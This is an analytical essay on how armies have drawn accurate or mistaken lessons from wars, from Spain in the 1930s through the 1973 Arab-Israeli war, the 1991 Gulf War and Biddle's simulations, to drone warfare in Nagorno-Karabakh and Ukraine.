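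Soviet engineers learned more from Spain than Soviet generals did. In early 1938 a design team from Kharkov heard a technical officer from the BT-5 regiment describe his experience there. The army had asked for a modest improvement on the BT, but the designers came away more convinced that the next tank needed a bigger gun and armour that could stop more powerful shells than the 37 mm ones used in Spain. They went on to produce the T-34, perhaps the most influential tank of the Second World War. Zaloga credits the unusual freedom of small design bureaus. The engineers also had an easier question to answer, because a hole in a tank's armour is much better evidence about armour than a lost battle is about how to organize an army.

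### The advice the Air Corps passed over

American airmen made little use of the lessons of Spain, but Juntunen concludes that the Army did not lack good information. Townsend Griffiss, an Air Corps captain and assistant attaché for air in Paris, spent much of the war in Spain, where he talked to Soviet pilots and Spanish mechanics. In reports of August 1937 and August 1938, he urged the Army to build aircraft specially for supporting ground troops and to train air and ground forces together in peacetime. He noticed that German airmen were perfecting bombing in direct liaison with infantry, and he thought the Germans might be studying how to overwhelm a defence with artillery, tanks and aircraft at the same time, much as they did in France in 1940.

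Sterling, in Yang's summary, treats the episode as a case of a service ignoring a lesson that did not fit its current work. The Air Corps was intent on strategic bombing and took little notice of German close air support. Cox, in *Beyond the Battle Line*, explains that the Air Corps Tactical School preferred targets behind the front and out of artillery range because they were more vulnerable and less heavily defended. That argument is reasonable, but it also suited the airmen's wish for independence.

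Griffiss also reported that the "complete invulnerability" of the modern bomber was a peacetime theory that no longer held, and that bombers needed fighters to protect them. In 1943 American bombers flew deep into Germany, beyond the range of their escorts, and suffered heavy losses.

The early German victories changed minds in Moscow, but mostly confirmed what American officers already believed. *An Alternative History of AirLand Battle, Part II* (Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander, 2022) describes how each branch of the American Army explained them. The Air Corps thought the bombing of Warsaw had been central to the defeat of Poland. The chief of infantry praised the German infantry. In February 1942 the chief of cavalry, John Herr, urged the Army's chief of staff to order an immediate increase in horse cavalry, which he saw as a key reason for German success. The Germans did have horse cavalry,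 so his argument had some basis in fact. The head of the new Armored Force rightly stressed the tanks, but even his manuals did not require air support.

### October 1973

*The "Lessons Learned" Trap and How to Avoid It* (O'Connell, 2016) traces the Israeli tank disaster of 1973 to the Suez campaign of 1956, when one armoured brigade did so brilliantly that commanders who had despised tanks became converts. Israel Tal, who took over the armoured corps in 1964, built a doctrine on the idea that tanks conquer and infantry mops up. He accepted that European armies needed a balance of tanks, infantry and guns, but argued that in open desert tanks could see and destroy anti-tank guns from long range, and enemy infantry with short-range weapons would have nowhere to hide.

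The doctrine worked superbly in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli leaders took the victory as proof of it, and also concluded that Arab infantry would run or surrender when the fighting became serious. Egyptian defenders at Um Katef in the Sinai had stopped two Israeli attacks before falling to a third, at night, but the Israelis treated this as an exception. They expanded from roughly 20 armoured battalions to 50.

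On October 6, 1973, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal. Over the next three days Israeli tank brigades counter-attacked and suffered very heavy losses. O'Connell gives three reasons: the brigades lacked mortars, artillery and above all infantry; they attacked piecemeal against much larger forces; and Egyptian infantry met them with grenades, rocket launchers and Sagger missiles. The Sagger was a Soviet missile that a soldier steered onto a tank by sending signals down a trailing wire.

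Many people outside Israel saw only the missiles and declared the tank obsolete. But Owen (2023), in *The false lessons of modern war*, points out that Israel had bought guided missiles before Egypt did and had a more advanced type in service. The Israelis had failed to imagine infantry that would hold its fire and let the tanks come close.

Owen and O'Connell disagree about the missing infantry. Owen calls it a myth that Israel had too many tanks for its infantry and guns, since in 1973 it had 50 tank battalions, 50 infantry battalions and 55 artillery battalions. But those totals seem compatible with O'Connell's account, because they don't show how many infantry battalions were with the tanks in the Sinai in the first three days, or whether they could keep up. Much of the mechanized infantry still rode in half-tracks from the Second World War because Tal had preferred to spend the money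 on tanks.

The Israelis corrected their tactics during the war. They dropped the doctrine of using tanks alone, taught crews new drills and put more infantry and artillery alongside the tanks. Tanks still did most of the fighting, and Israel recovered from its early defeats. This is some of the best evidence against the verdict on the tank, because the missiles were the same in the third week as in the first, and the main change was in how the Israelis fought.

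### How many tanks the missiles destroyed

According to Owen, an Israeli general let slip within two years of the 1973 war that guided missiles had caused only about 25% of Israel's tank losses. Owen names neither the general nor any document, so the figure is only a rough indication. Owen also reports that Israel began the war with 2,100 tanks and lost about 1,100, but recovered and repaired all but 410 of those. If the 25% and 1,100 figures are right and count losses in the same way, missiles knocked out about 275 tanks, many of which probably went back into service.

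The missiles may have been important even if the 25% figure is reliable. The figure leaves out rocket launchers and grenades, which Egyptian infantry also used to stop tanks. It presumably averages the whole war, including the fighting after the Israelis had adapted, so the share in the first three days in the Sinai may have been much higher. The figure is evidence against the claim that missiles had made tanks useless, but missiles could still have made unsupported tank charges suicidal.

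Israel's purchases are firmer evidence of what Israelis concluded. By 1982 they had 90 tank battalions, 80 infantry battalions and 80 artillery battalions, with enough extra guns to equal about 120 artillery battalions. They had bought many more tanks and even more firepower. Writers declared the tank obsolete again after Lebanon in 2006, and when drones began destroying tanks in Ukraine. After 2006, as after 1973, the Israelis responded with better protection and combined tactics. These precedents are a good reason to start out sceptical of the next such claim, though they cannot show that every future weapon will be countered.

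### From Starry's visit to AirLand Battle

The American Army studied the 1973 war more closely than perhaps any other foreign war. Soon after the fighting it sent Major General Donn Starry to Israel to collect lessons. He reported to William DePuy, the head of the Army's new Training and Doctrine Command, who used the findings in the 1976 edition of the Army's main field manual, *Operations*. DePuy and his staff wrote that modern weapons had become far more lethal, that the Army should expect to fight outnumbered in Europe, and that it had to win the first battle. They planned to do this by shifting armoured units quickly into the path of the main Soviet attack, a method that became known as the active defence.

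Many officers disliked the manual, mainly because they found it too defensive. Starry had helped to write it, but when he later commanded a corps in Germany, he came to worry about the second and third waves of Soviet forces behind the first. He succeeded DePuy in 1977. The 1982 edition replaced the active defence with AirLand Battle, in which ground and air forces would fight the first wave at the front while striking the later ones deep in the rear. The Army and Air Force later agreed on 31 initiatives to make their forces work together.

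Yang presents AirLand Battle as a rare success, in which Starry's findings on combined arms and air-ground coordination led to real change over ten years. There are good reasons to accept this view, as the war was unusually similar to the one the Army feared. Israel used much the same equipment as NATO, and most of its units were about as well trained. The main lesson, that tanks need close support, also applied to Europe. Tal had thought that tanks could do without it in the desert, if anywhere. If they needed it there, they were even more likely to need it among the towns and woods of Germany.

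The lesson about lethality was weaker. By Owen's figures, Israel lost an average of 117 dead a day in 1973, compared with 176 a day in 1967. Nobody had said the 1967 war began a new age of warfare. However, Owen adds that 40% of Israeli losses in 1973 came in the first four days. If that holds for deaths, Israel lost more than 220 dead a day in that period, which gives some support to DePuy's concern with the first battle.

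The Army may also not have needed the war to change its doctrine. It had created Training and Doctrine Command in July 1973, three months before the fighting, and after Vietnam its leaders already wanted to turn back to Europe. Within six years they drew two different doctrines from the same war, so the war cannot have dictated either. They were also selective about which lessons they adopted. Owen notes that after 1973 Israel dug anti-tank ditches and laid minefields on the Golan Heights, developed long-range missiles that could hit tanks out of sight, and invested heavily in drones. NATO did not build such defenses along the border between the two Germanys or develop such missiles, and it gave drones less attention.

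Some of the observers advised the Army that armoured formations would gain most from more combat troops, while others favoured more supply and repair troops. According to Yang, the Army experimented with both ideas for several years, dividing its limited resources between them. This was wasteful, but arguably better than choosing the answer that suited the most powerful general.

To examine the question of motive, Johnson and Alessi-Friedlander imagine a history in which the Army sets up its doctrine command in 1970 and builds its reforms on Israel's triumph of 1967. When the 1973 war comes, the Army's leaders have reputations and budgets to protect, and they are strongly tempted to treat the war as proof that they were right. In reality the reforms had barely begun, and Israel's near-defeat alarmed the Army into looking for its own faults. A fictional history cannot prove anything about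 the real one, but it is plausible that an organization learns more easily from a war that comes before it has committed itself.

A fairly good test of whether the Army learned from the 1973 war is whether it did anything that it would not have done for its own convenience. By that test it learned something. Under the 31 initiatives, the Army and the Air Force each gave up programmes that the other could run better, which services rarely do willingly. The Army also built the National Training Center in the California desert, where whole battalions fight mock battles and which traces its existence partly to 1973. The Army already wanted to prepare for war in Europe, and the 1973 war then supplied much of the content of those preparations and most of the urgency. It is unknown whether the AirLand Battle doctrine would have stopped the Soviet army, because it was never used against it. Its first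 large test came in 1991, against Iraq.

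## The Gulf War of 1991 and the belief in a revolution in warfare

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on January 17, 1991, sent in ground troops on February 24, and freed Kuwait about four days later. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the coalition's dead at 240 out of 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. This gave people good reason to revise their views, since even the best published forecast of coalition losses had been about three times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200.

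Television viewers had also watched guided bombs hit their targets with great accuracy. But only about 8% of the bombs were precision-guided, according to a paper by Tsukamoto for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. The armed forces chose which film to release, so the footage was poor evidence about the bombing as a whole.

Many observers concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. They expected precise air and missile strikes to dominate future wars, and the struggle for information to matter more than breaking through with tanks. The Soviet General Staff had been forecasting something similar since the late 1970s. According to Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*, American generals presented the war as a model of future conflict and rushed to codify its lessons. Each service drew its own lessons. RAND's *Bounding the airpower debate* (1997) describes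 airmen who thought stealth and precision could now largely decide a war, and soldiers who insisted that only troops on the ground could assure victory.

The Pentagon later used the Gulf War as the standard for sizing its forces and tested new weapons in simulated Gulf Wars. Some analysts wanted to protect spending on new weapons even at the expense of training. But as early as 1994, Bloomgarden and Conetta argued that the Cold War had tended to level the technological differences between opponents, and that its end had exposed them. If so, the end of the Cold War explained part of what looked like a change in weapons.

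### Why bombing and better tanks do not explain the losses

Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, examined the usual explanations one at a time. He found that bombing had left many Iraqis able and willing to resist. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived it, and the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite force, lost less than 24% of its tanks. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Guard fired back and even counter-attacked. Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Bourque's *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War* also concludes that the Guard fought bravely but ineptly.

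The American army's M1A1 tank had thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, as well as better armour and ammunition. But the Marines mostly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which had none of these advantages, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the National Training Center, a resident force playing an enemy equipped with Soviet T-72 tanks almost always beat visiting units with M1A1s. The residents knew the ground, which must account for some of their success, but the M1A1 did not guarantee an easy victory.

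Iraqi incompetence cannot be the whole explanation either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British who fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941 were also far more skilled than their enemies, but their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's in 1991.

Biddle therefore proposed that new technology had made mistakes much more damaging. The Guard made many mistakes. It piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were the only distinctive features of a flat desert, so the Americans could see where to aim, and their rounds went through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Guard's forward outposts also failed to warn the main force of the attack. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, and when the first tank shells landed, many apparently mistook them for another air raid and ran to the shelters.

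### Refighting 73 Easting on a computer

On February 26, 1991, in a sandstorm, part of the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Researchers later surveyed the battlefield and interviewed participants to reconstruct the battle minute by minute. Biddle used Janus, an army combat simulation, to rerun the battle with some conditions changed.

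| Run | American thermal sights | American air supremacy | Iraqi tanks properly dug in | Iraqis warned | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 |
| D | No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| E | No | Yes | No | No | 16 |
| F | No | No | No | No | 40 |
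| G, with a strung-out American formation | Yes | Yes | No | No | More than 25 |

In run A the Americans kept all their technology but lost more than 70% of their vehicles. Thermal sights had let them see at least 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis in the storm, but in this run the Iraqi tanks were hidden below ground level, where the sights could not detect them. The tanks came up to fire only when the Americans were close enough to be seen with ordinary optics.

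Biddle's simulation shows why he thought skill and technology interact. The Americans lost three more vehicles than in the base case when the Iraqis were only dug in, and practically no more when they were only warned. If those effects added up, correcting both mistakes would have brought American losses to about 5. In the simulation they reached almost 50, because either mistake alone had been enough to ruin the defence. The value of thermal sights also depended on Iraqi mistakes. Removing the sights raised American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, and by 37 when the Iraqis had been warned.

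In Run F, the Iraqis made both mistakes and still destroyed 40 vehicles, which counts against the idea that Iraqi mistakes explain everything. Run G shows that the Americans also needed to be skilled.

These figures do not forecast how a slightly better Iraqi army would have done, because Janus gives troops American levels of skill unless the analyst programs in a mistake. The Iraqis in run A were in effect Americans with Iraqi equipment. The eight runs also cover only a quarter of the 32 possible combinations of these five conditions, and all simulate one battle.

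Still, the runs suggest that an army with the new weapons could win with few losses against an opponent that made serious mistakes, but not against every opponent. The victory itself, like other victories over weak opponents, could hardly show whether the weapons would work as well against a more competent army. It was strong evidence, though, that warfare had changed significantly since 1967.

### The replies of 1997

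*International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three replies in 1997. Biddle answered them there and, at more length, in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997), which is the basis for the summary here.

Daryl Press thought the coalition's skill and its technology would each have been enough without the other. For skill, he cited the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. For technology, he cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fired at M1A1s from close range and supposedly could not penetrate their armour. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan had mostly been defending, which usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin the Iraqis did destroy four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear. They had at least 76 T-72s there but scored only four to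 11 hits in all, so the battle is weak evidence of what good gunners would have done.

Press may still have been right that skill alone was enough for a lopsided victory. It had given Israel one in 1967, and it could well have given the coalition one in 1991. But Biddle had the harder task of explaining why the coalition's losses were ten times lower than Israel's, and it was these low losses that had persuaded people that warfare had changed.

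Keaney (1997), in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*, gave more credit to the bombing and considered 73 Easting unrepresentative. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts agreed about the bombing, and argued that the coalition's real advantage was "situation awareness", or understanding of what was happening on the battlefield. They also accused Biddle of generalizing from one brief engagement.

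The simulation fills about eight of the article's 40 pages, and Biddle's comparisons with the Marines and with earlier wars do not depend on it, so the charge is less serious than it would be if the simulation were his only evidence. Biddle also had a good answer on air power. Iraqi troops had been almost as clumsy in their long war with Iran, when they faced no serious threat from the air, and in 1991 roughly five Iraqi divisions moved into the Americans' path after the ground attack had begun. As for situation awareness, the Iraqis surprised the coalition at Burqan and at the town of Khafji but lost both battles.

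Mahnken and Watts made a stronger point when they said that Biddle could not rule out a future revolution, though Biddle had said so too. They disagreed with him about who had the burden of proof, and it seems fair to ask for more proof from people who want to rebuild an army around a prediction.

### Foreign armies and the American debate

*Why the Gulf War Still Matters* (Garrity 1993), a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, drew on expert studies of more than twenty countries. It found that foreign officers had expected the coalition to win, but were surprised or even stunned by how quickly it won and how few losses it took.

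Foreign observers often drew conclusions that fitted their own situation. In Moscow, an "Old School" held that Iraq had been too inept to give Soviet doctrine and equipment a fair test, while more radical officers believed that a country could now be defeated from the air without being occupied. The Israelis, who had heard predictions of the tank's demise before, saw gradual change rather than a revolution. A retired Indian army chief drew the lesson "Don't fight the Americans without nuclear weapons." The French defence minister, Pierre Joxe, said that France would have been "almost blind" without American intelligence, and his ministry wanted more satellites.

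Garrity found that the war mostly reinforced plans that armed forces already had, and that no country tried to match the United States in every area, partly because of the cost. Many foreign militaries also lacked the means to work out for themselves what the Americans had done, so they followed the debate in the United States. Because many of them relied on the same source, agreement among twenty armies was much weaker evidence than it looked.

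### China's response

Since the mid-1980s, China's planners had been shifting from preparing for a great war with the Soviet Union to preparing for small wars near China's own borders. But some leaders still believed that numbers and motivation could make up for poor technology, and even professional officers expected Iraq to drag the coalition into a long and costly war. The result shocked them. According to Garrity, Chinese military leaders began to say publicly that they were twenty to thirty years behind the West.

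The armed forces then concentrated on a few weaknesses:

- electronic warfare, which they made their main technical priority
- command, communications and early warning
- night vision, along with more training at night
- air defence, for which they were reportedly buying advanced Russian missiles
- small rapid-response units in which the services worked together

China also bought some Su-27 fighters from Russia, but its leaders kept to their 1979 policy of putting the country's general technological progress ahead of new weapons for the army. Garrity judged that Beijing was "not being stampeded" into replacing its weapons on a large scale.

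Chinese officers seem to have had good reason to revise their views, because they had in effect made a forecast and it had failed badly. Iraq's situation was also closer to China's than is usual in such comparisons. China's Academy of Military Sciences called the country's own air defence "extremely weak", and much of the equipment the coalition destroyed was Chinese-made. The Chinese also did not credit everything to technology, and a common view in China was that Iraq had lost because of obsolete military theories and ineffective command, which is fairly close to Biddle's account.

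The new view of warfare suited some of the people who adopted it. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, the Party had doubted the army's loyalty and stressed political control, and the war helped professional officers argue for expertise again. The war was also weak evidence that a well-trained army with old weapons was doomed, because Iraq's army was not well trained. The Chinese did not overreact by giving up on training and buying only hardware. Garrity wrote too early to know how well the reforms would work.

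### Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq from 2003

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until it agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, notes that substantial Kosovar ground forces were also fighting the Serbs, as Bosnian ones had earlier in the decade, but that this barely weakened the belief that America could get its way largely through air power. Airman-Scholar (2000), a journal of the US Air Force Academy, more cautiously called Kosovo's lessons "more ambiguous" than those of 1991. The campaign supports the claim that precise bombing can coerce a small state with few deaths among the attacker's forces. But it took almost twice as long as the whole Gulf War, and because NATO never attacked on the ground, the campaign did not test Biddle's argument about ground combat.

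The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a better test. A much smaller ground force than in 1991 took Baghdad in three weeks with few losses, and believers in the revolution could fairly count that as a success. But Biddle had written in 1996 that the United States could well win again with very few losses against an enemy no more skilled than the Iraqis, and in 2003 it was fighting the Iraqis again. The invasion confirmed that the 1991 result could be repeated, but left open what would happen against a skilled army.

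The revolution in military affairs was a theory about battles between armies, so the insurgency that followed is not strictly evidence against it. The overgeneralization was to treat such battles as the hard part of the war. In February 2003 Eric Shinseki, the American army's chief of staff, told Congress that occupying Iraq would take something like several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that this was far too high, and that it was hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order after the war than to win it. Shinseki had commanded NATO's peacekeepers in Bosnia, a more suitable reference class for the occupation. Nearly 4,500 American service members had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, fewer than 150 of them before President Bush declared major combat over on May 1, 2003.

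## Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

The wars against Iraq did not show how well the new weapons would work against a capable opponent, and the next war that many observers took for a revolution in warfare added little evidence. On September 27, 2020, Azerbaijan attacked to recover Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its internationally recognized borders that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. After 44 days, Armenia accepted a truce that Russia had arranged and gave up much of the land.

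Azerbaijan's best-known drone was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted six-metre aircraft that carries small missiles. Azerbaijan also had Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. It used old An-2 biplanes, refitted to fly by remote control, as bait. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed the radars' positions, and Azerbaijan then attacked the radars.

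Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, TB2 drones flew too high for several of these systems to reach. The newer Tor missile system could hit a TB2, but Hecht thinks Armenia had only six (*Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, 2022).

Armenia had reason to take Azerbaijan's drones seriously, since Azerbaijan had used Israeli ones against it in 2016. But in a skirmish in July 2020 the Armenians believed they had shot down more than a dozen, and one of their generals boasted that people had thought these drones indestructible. Hecht suggests that this may have made Armenia complacent. If so, Armenia overgeneralized from a small success, since by September Azerbaijan had added the TB2, which could fire from up to eight kilometres away.

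Azerbaijan posted videos of its strikes online and showed them on digital billboards in Baku. Commentators asked whether tanks were obsolete. A German defence institute concluded that Germany's forces would have had little chance against such drones. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, called the war a milestone and a "glimpse of future battlefields", though he admitted it was not yet entirely clear how Azerbaijan had done it.

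### What the videos left out

Unlike a howitzer, a TB2 drone films its own attacks. Kofman and Nersisyan warned in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In* (2020) that a social media feed full of drone video could make drones look dominant even while armour, artillery and rockets still caused many of the casualties. Armies also publish their hits but not their misses. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst, later said of Ukraine that even the least successful units will probably show their most successful strikes, according to Defense One's *US shouldn't learn the wrong lessons about Ukraine's drones, expert says* (2024). If two teams each fly 100 times a month, and one hits its target on 5% of flights and the other on 43%, both can post a good video every week, so viewers can hardly tell them apart.

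The pictures are still useful to someone who knows what they leave out. Hecht compared the photographs and videos collected by the research group Oryx with the total Armenian losses that Azerbaijan's president claimed. The pictures covered nearly 60% of that total, and drones had destroyed 75% of the items in them. Drones therefore account for about 45% of the total if other weapons destroyed everything unphotographed, and about 85% if drones destroyed all of it. The lower end of that range seems more likely because drones film their own strikes, although Hecht thinks drones also hit many unphotographed trucks far behind the front. Both figures depend on the president's total, which he had reason to inflate.

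Even 45% is a large share for one kind of weapon, but it comes to only 13 confirmed drone kills a day. Azerbaijan's soldiers also had to fight hard for their victory. By Azerbaijan's own count, at least 2,900 of them died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing.

People can also discount footage too much. In the article that warned about drone video, Kofman and Nersisyan saw little evidence that Azerbaijan would make tremendous progress in the coming weeks, but it won less than four weeks later. In *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020), Kofman admitted he was surprised and explained that Armenian forces had been wearing down for some time before they lost much ground. He still called the drones an evolution in air power more than a revolution, and warned against carelessly applying the war's lessons to Russia or China, whose air defences were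 far better.

### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) made the fullest case against a drone revolution in *International Security*. They built on Biddle's theory of the "modern system", which holds that armies since the First World War have survived heavy fire through cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between different arms. They argued that air warfare became just as deadly from the 1960s, when missiles and sensors improved so much that an enemy could probably hit anything it could see. Aircraft and air defences have since competed to find each other while staying hidden. This is especially hard for air defences, because using radar to search the sky reveals their position.

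On this view, air defences can still shoot drones down, and jammers can cut the radio link to the pilot. Drones do well when jamming, decoys and skilled crews support them and the enemy has few means of countering them.

Calcara and colleagues used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test three claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, help the weak against the strong, and make close combat unnecessary. Some of the drone types that succeeded over Nagorno-Karabakh had already fallen to air defences in Libya and Syria, so the drones alone cannot explain that success. The war did not favour the weak either. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 and Armenia $638 million, and when Armenia grew desperate it fired ballistic missiles. Azerbaijan also relied on close combat to take the town of Shusha. About 400 of its special forces climbed there through forests and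 ravines and fought some 2,000 Armenians in the streets, in fog that kept the drones from helping. Armenia gave in after the town fell.

The comparison with Libya and Syria is the strongest part of the argument. The battle of Shusha is weaker evidence, because by then drones had been destroying Armenian guns and trucks for six weeks.

Calcara and colleagues blame the Armenians for moving in large groups in the open. Hecht also rejects the idea of a tactical revolution, but replies that the Armenians had little vegetation to hide in, that some videos show drones hitting equipment under nets or in small woods, and that hidden troops cannot counter-attack. If Hecht is right, armies need weapons that shoot drones down, and skill at hiding will matter less than Biddle's theory suggests.

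*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* also focused on large drones like the TB2. Readers who applied its title to all drones were overgeneralizing too.

### The TB2 in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, the TB2 drone became so popular in Ukraine that it had its own song. By mid-March, analysts had confirmed that TB2s had hit nearly 60 tanks, air-defence vehicles, supply trucks and locomotives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just brought back its Bayraktar TB-2 drones*. Observers called it a game changer and a miracle weapon, but Péria-Peigne (2023) found in *TB2 Bayraktar* that the drone was capable yet limited, and priced accordingly.

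Then Russia organized its air defences properly. By 2023 Ukraine had largely stopped using TB2s for attacks, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again*. In Defense News' *Are the once-vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (2023), a Ukrainian intelligence colonel said he did not want to call them useless, but that it was hard to find situations to use them in. Later the TB2s began striking again, perhaps partly because Russian air-defence units were short of missiles. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes signs of such a shortage. The TB2's success rose and fell with the state of Russia's defences, much as the theory of hiding and finding predicts.

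### How many casualties small drones cause

Ukraine turned racing drones into weapons, and Russia soon copied them. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed through goggles and flies the drone into the target, where it explodes. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research centre OSW, explains that Kyiv saw drones as a way to offset Russia's superiority in artillery.

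Several estimates of the damage drones do measure different things. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024*, a paper for the British research institute RUSI, estimated the share of Russian equipment losses caused by drones, which the article *Engines of war* reports. Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* gives Ukrainian officials' figure for the share of strikes on Russian targets made by drones in 2025. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) gives a Latvian intelligence service's estimate of the share of casualties. The share of civilian casualties below is calculated from the United Nations' count in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026).

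| Estimate from | Drones' share | Share of what | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds | 60–70% | Damaged and destroyed Russian equipment | Analysts' estimate |
| Ukrainian officials, for 2025 | 80% | Russian soldiers, equipment and vehicles that Ukraine hit | Ukraine's own military reporting |
| Latvian intelligence, January 2026 | 70–80% | Killed and injured on both sides | Intelligence assessment |
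| United Nations, first half of 2026 | 30% (short-range drones) | Civilians killed and injured | Count of documented cases |

Only the United Nations count of civilian casualties is based on documented individual cases. It is of little use for estimating casualties among soldiers, because many civilians are hit far from the front by long-range missiles and drones. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking service, found that the 70% to 90% figures for all casualties come mainly from statements by Ukrainian officials.

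The official figures are also hard to reconcile. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that drones struck 35,000 Russian troops in December 2025 (Kabachynskyi, 2026). Euromaidan Press (2026) put Russia's losses from all causes in June 2026 at about 39,300, the most since March 2025. If both figures are right, Russia lost fewer than 39,300 troops in December, and drones caused at least 89% of those losses. Drones' share may have risen that high, or the reports may count some soldiers twice.

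Still, drones probably do cause most casualties. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones for Ukraine for six months in 2024 and 2025, thought a share of 60% to 70% was broadly accurate, even though he was critical of FPV drones (Jajcay 2025, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*).

Jajcay recorded that his team hit the intended target on 43% of its flights, or on 20% to 30% of its missions when those called off before launch are included. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the flights. Most flights were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and only a single-digit percentage of missions achieved something that no other weapon could have done. So even if FPV drones cause a high share of casualties, an army without them would not necessarily have caused that many fewer. The share partly depends on which other weapons commanders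 had and how often they chose drones even when those weapons were available.

Jajcay concluded that NATO armies should buy mortars rather than FPV drones, since a shell costs less than $100 and an FPV flight about $500. But he does not say how many shells a mortar needs per hit. At a 43% hit rate, each drone hit costs about $1,160, so the mortar is cheaper only if it needs fewer than about a dozen shells. His figures also come from one team using radio-controlled drones. Some units now steer drones through an optical fibre, which an enemy can't jam, although the fibre can snag and roughly doubles the drone's price.

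### Has cheap mass changed ground combat?

Biddle argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine showed gradual change in warfare rather than a revolution. Attacks had succeeded where defences were thin and failed where they were deep and well prepared, though the technology was similar in both cases. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. Kofman met the crew of an American-made Bradley armoured vehicle that had taken more than 20 hits from FPV drones.

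Others think drones are now so cheap and numerous that skill and adaptation can no longer restore the old way of fighting. Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, as Ukraine learned to counter infiltration and its drones kept killing advancing infantry. Drones have also helped attackers. According to ISW, an American research group, Russia used them from early 2025 to cut Ukrainian supply routes ahead of its summer offensive, a job armies used to give to aircraft.

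In *Precise mass in action*, Plichta challenges the sceptics' assumption that vulnerability to air defence makes drones weak. He found that Ukraine's long-range one-way drones did severe harm to Russia even though Russia could shoot them down. Militarnyi reports that RUSI estimated only about 10% reached their targets. Even at that rate, the drones may be worth launching if ten of them cost much less than the oil refinery they are aimed at. Calcara and colleagues, by contrast, wrote about aircraft that their owners could not afford to lose so often.

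The two camps partly disagree about what counts as a revolution. The Latvian service thinks drones have made the fighting more dynamic at the tactical level but reduced either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. On this view, drones give neither side an edge, but they have surely changed ground combat, as machine guns and artillery had by 1915. An attack by an army with plentiful artillery, air power and short-range air defence against an enemy with masses of drones would test the two views. If it succeeded, Biddle would look right. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has that combination, and experts in Baker, *Drones haven't won the fight in Ukraine*, describe the heavy use of drones as a workaround for such weaknesses.

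### Wars in the air and at sea

The theory of hiding and finding predicts that in a war between air forces, the side with better sensors, jamming, missiles and crews will win, and drones will mostly help other weapons reach their targets. Justin Bronk of RUSI gave Forces News a similar view of drones' role. The case for cheap mass predicts instead that attackers will exhaust the defenders' missiles and destroy expensive aircraft on the ground.

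In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia, and damaged bombers at several bases. One base was 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025). Both sides of the debate over drones can cite this raid. Cheap drones damaged expensive bombers, but the attack worked because Ukraine hid the trucks and Russia parked its bombers in the open.

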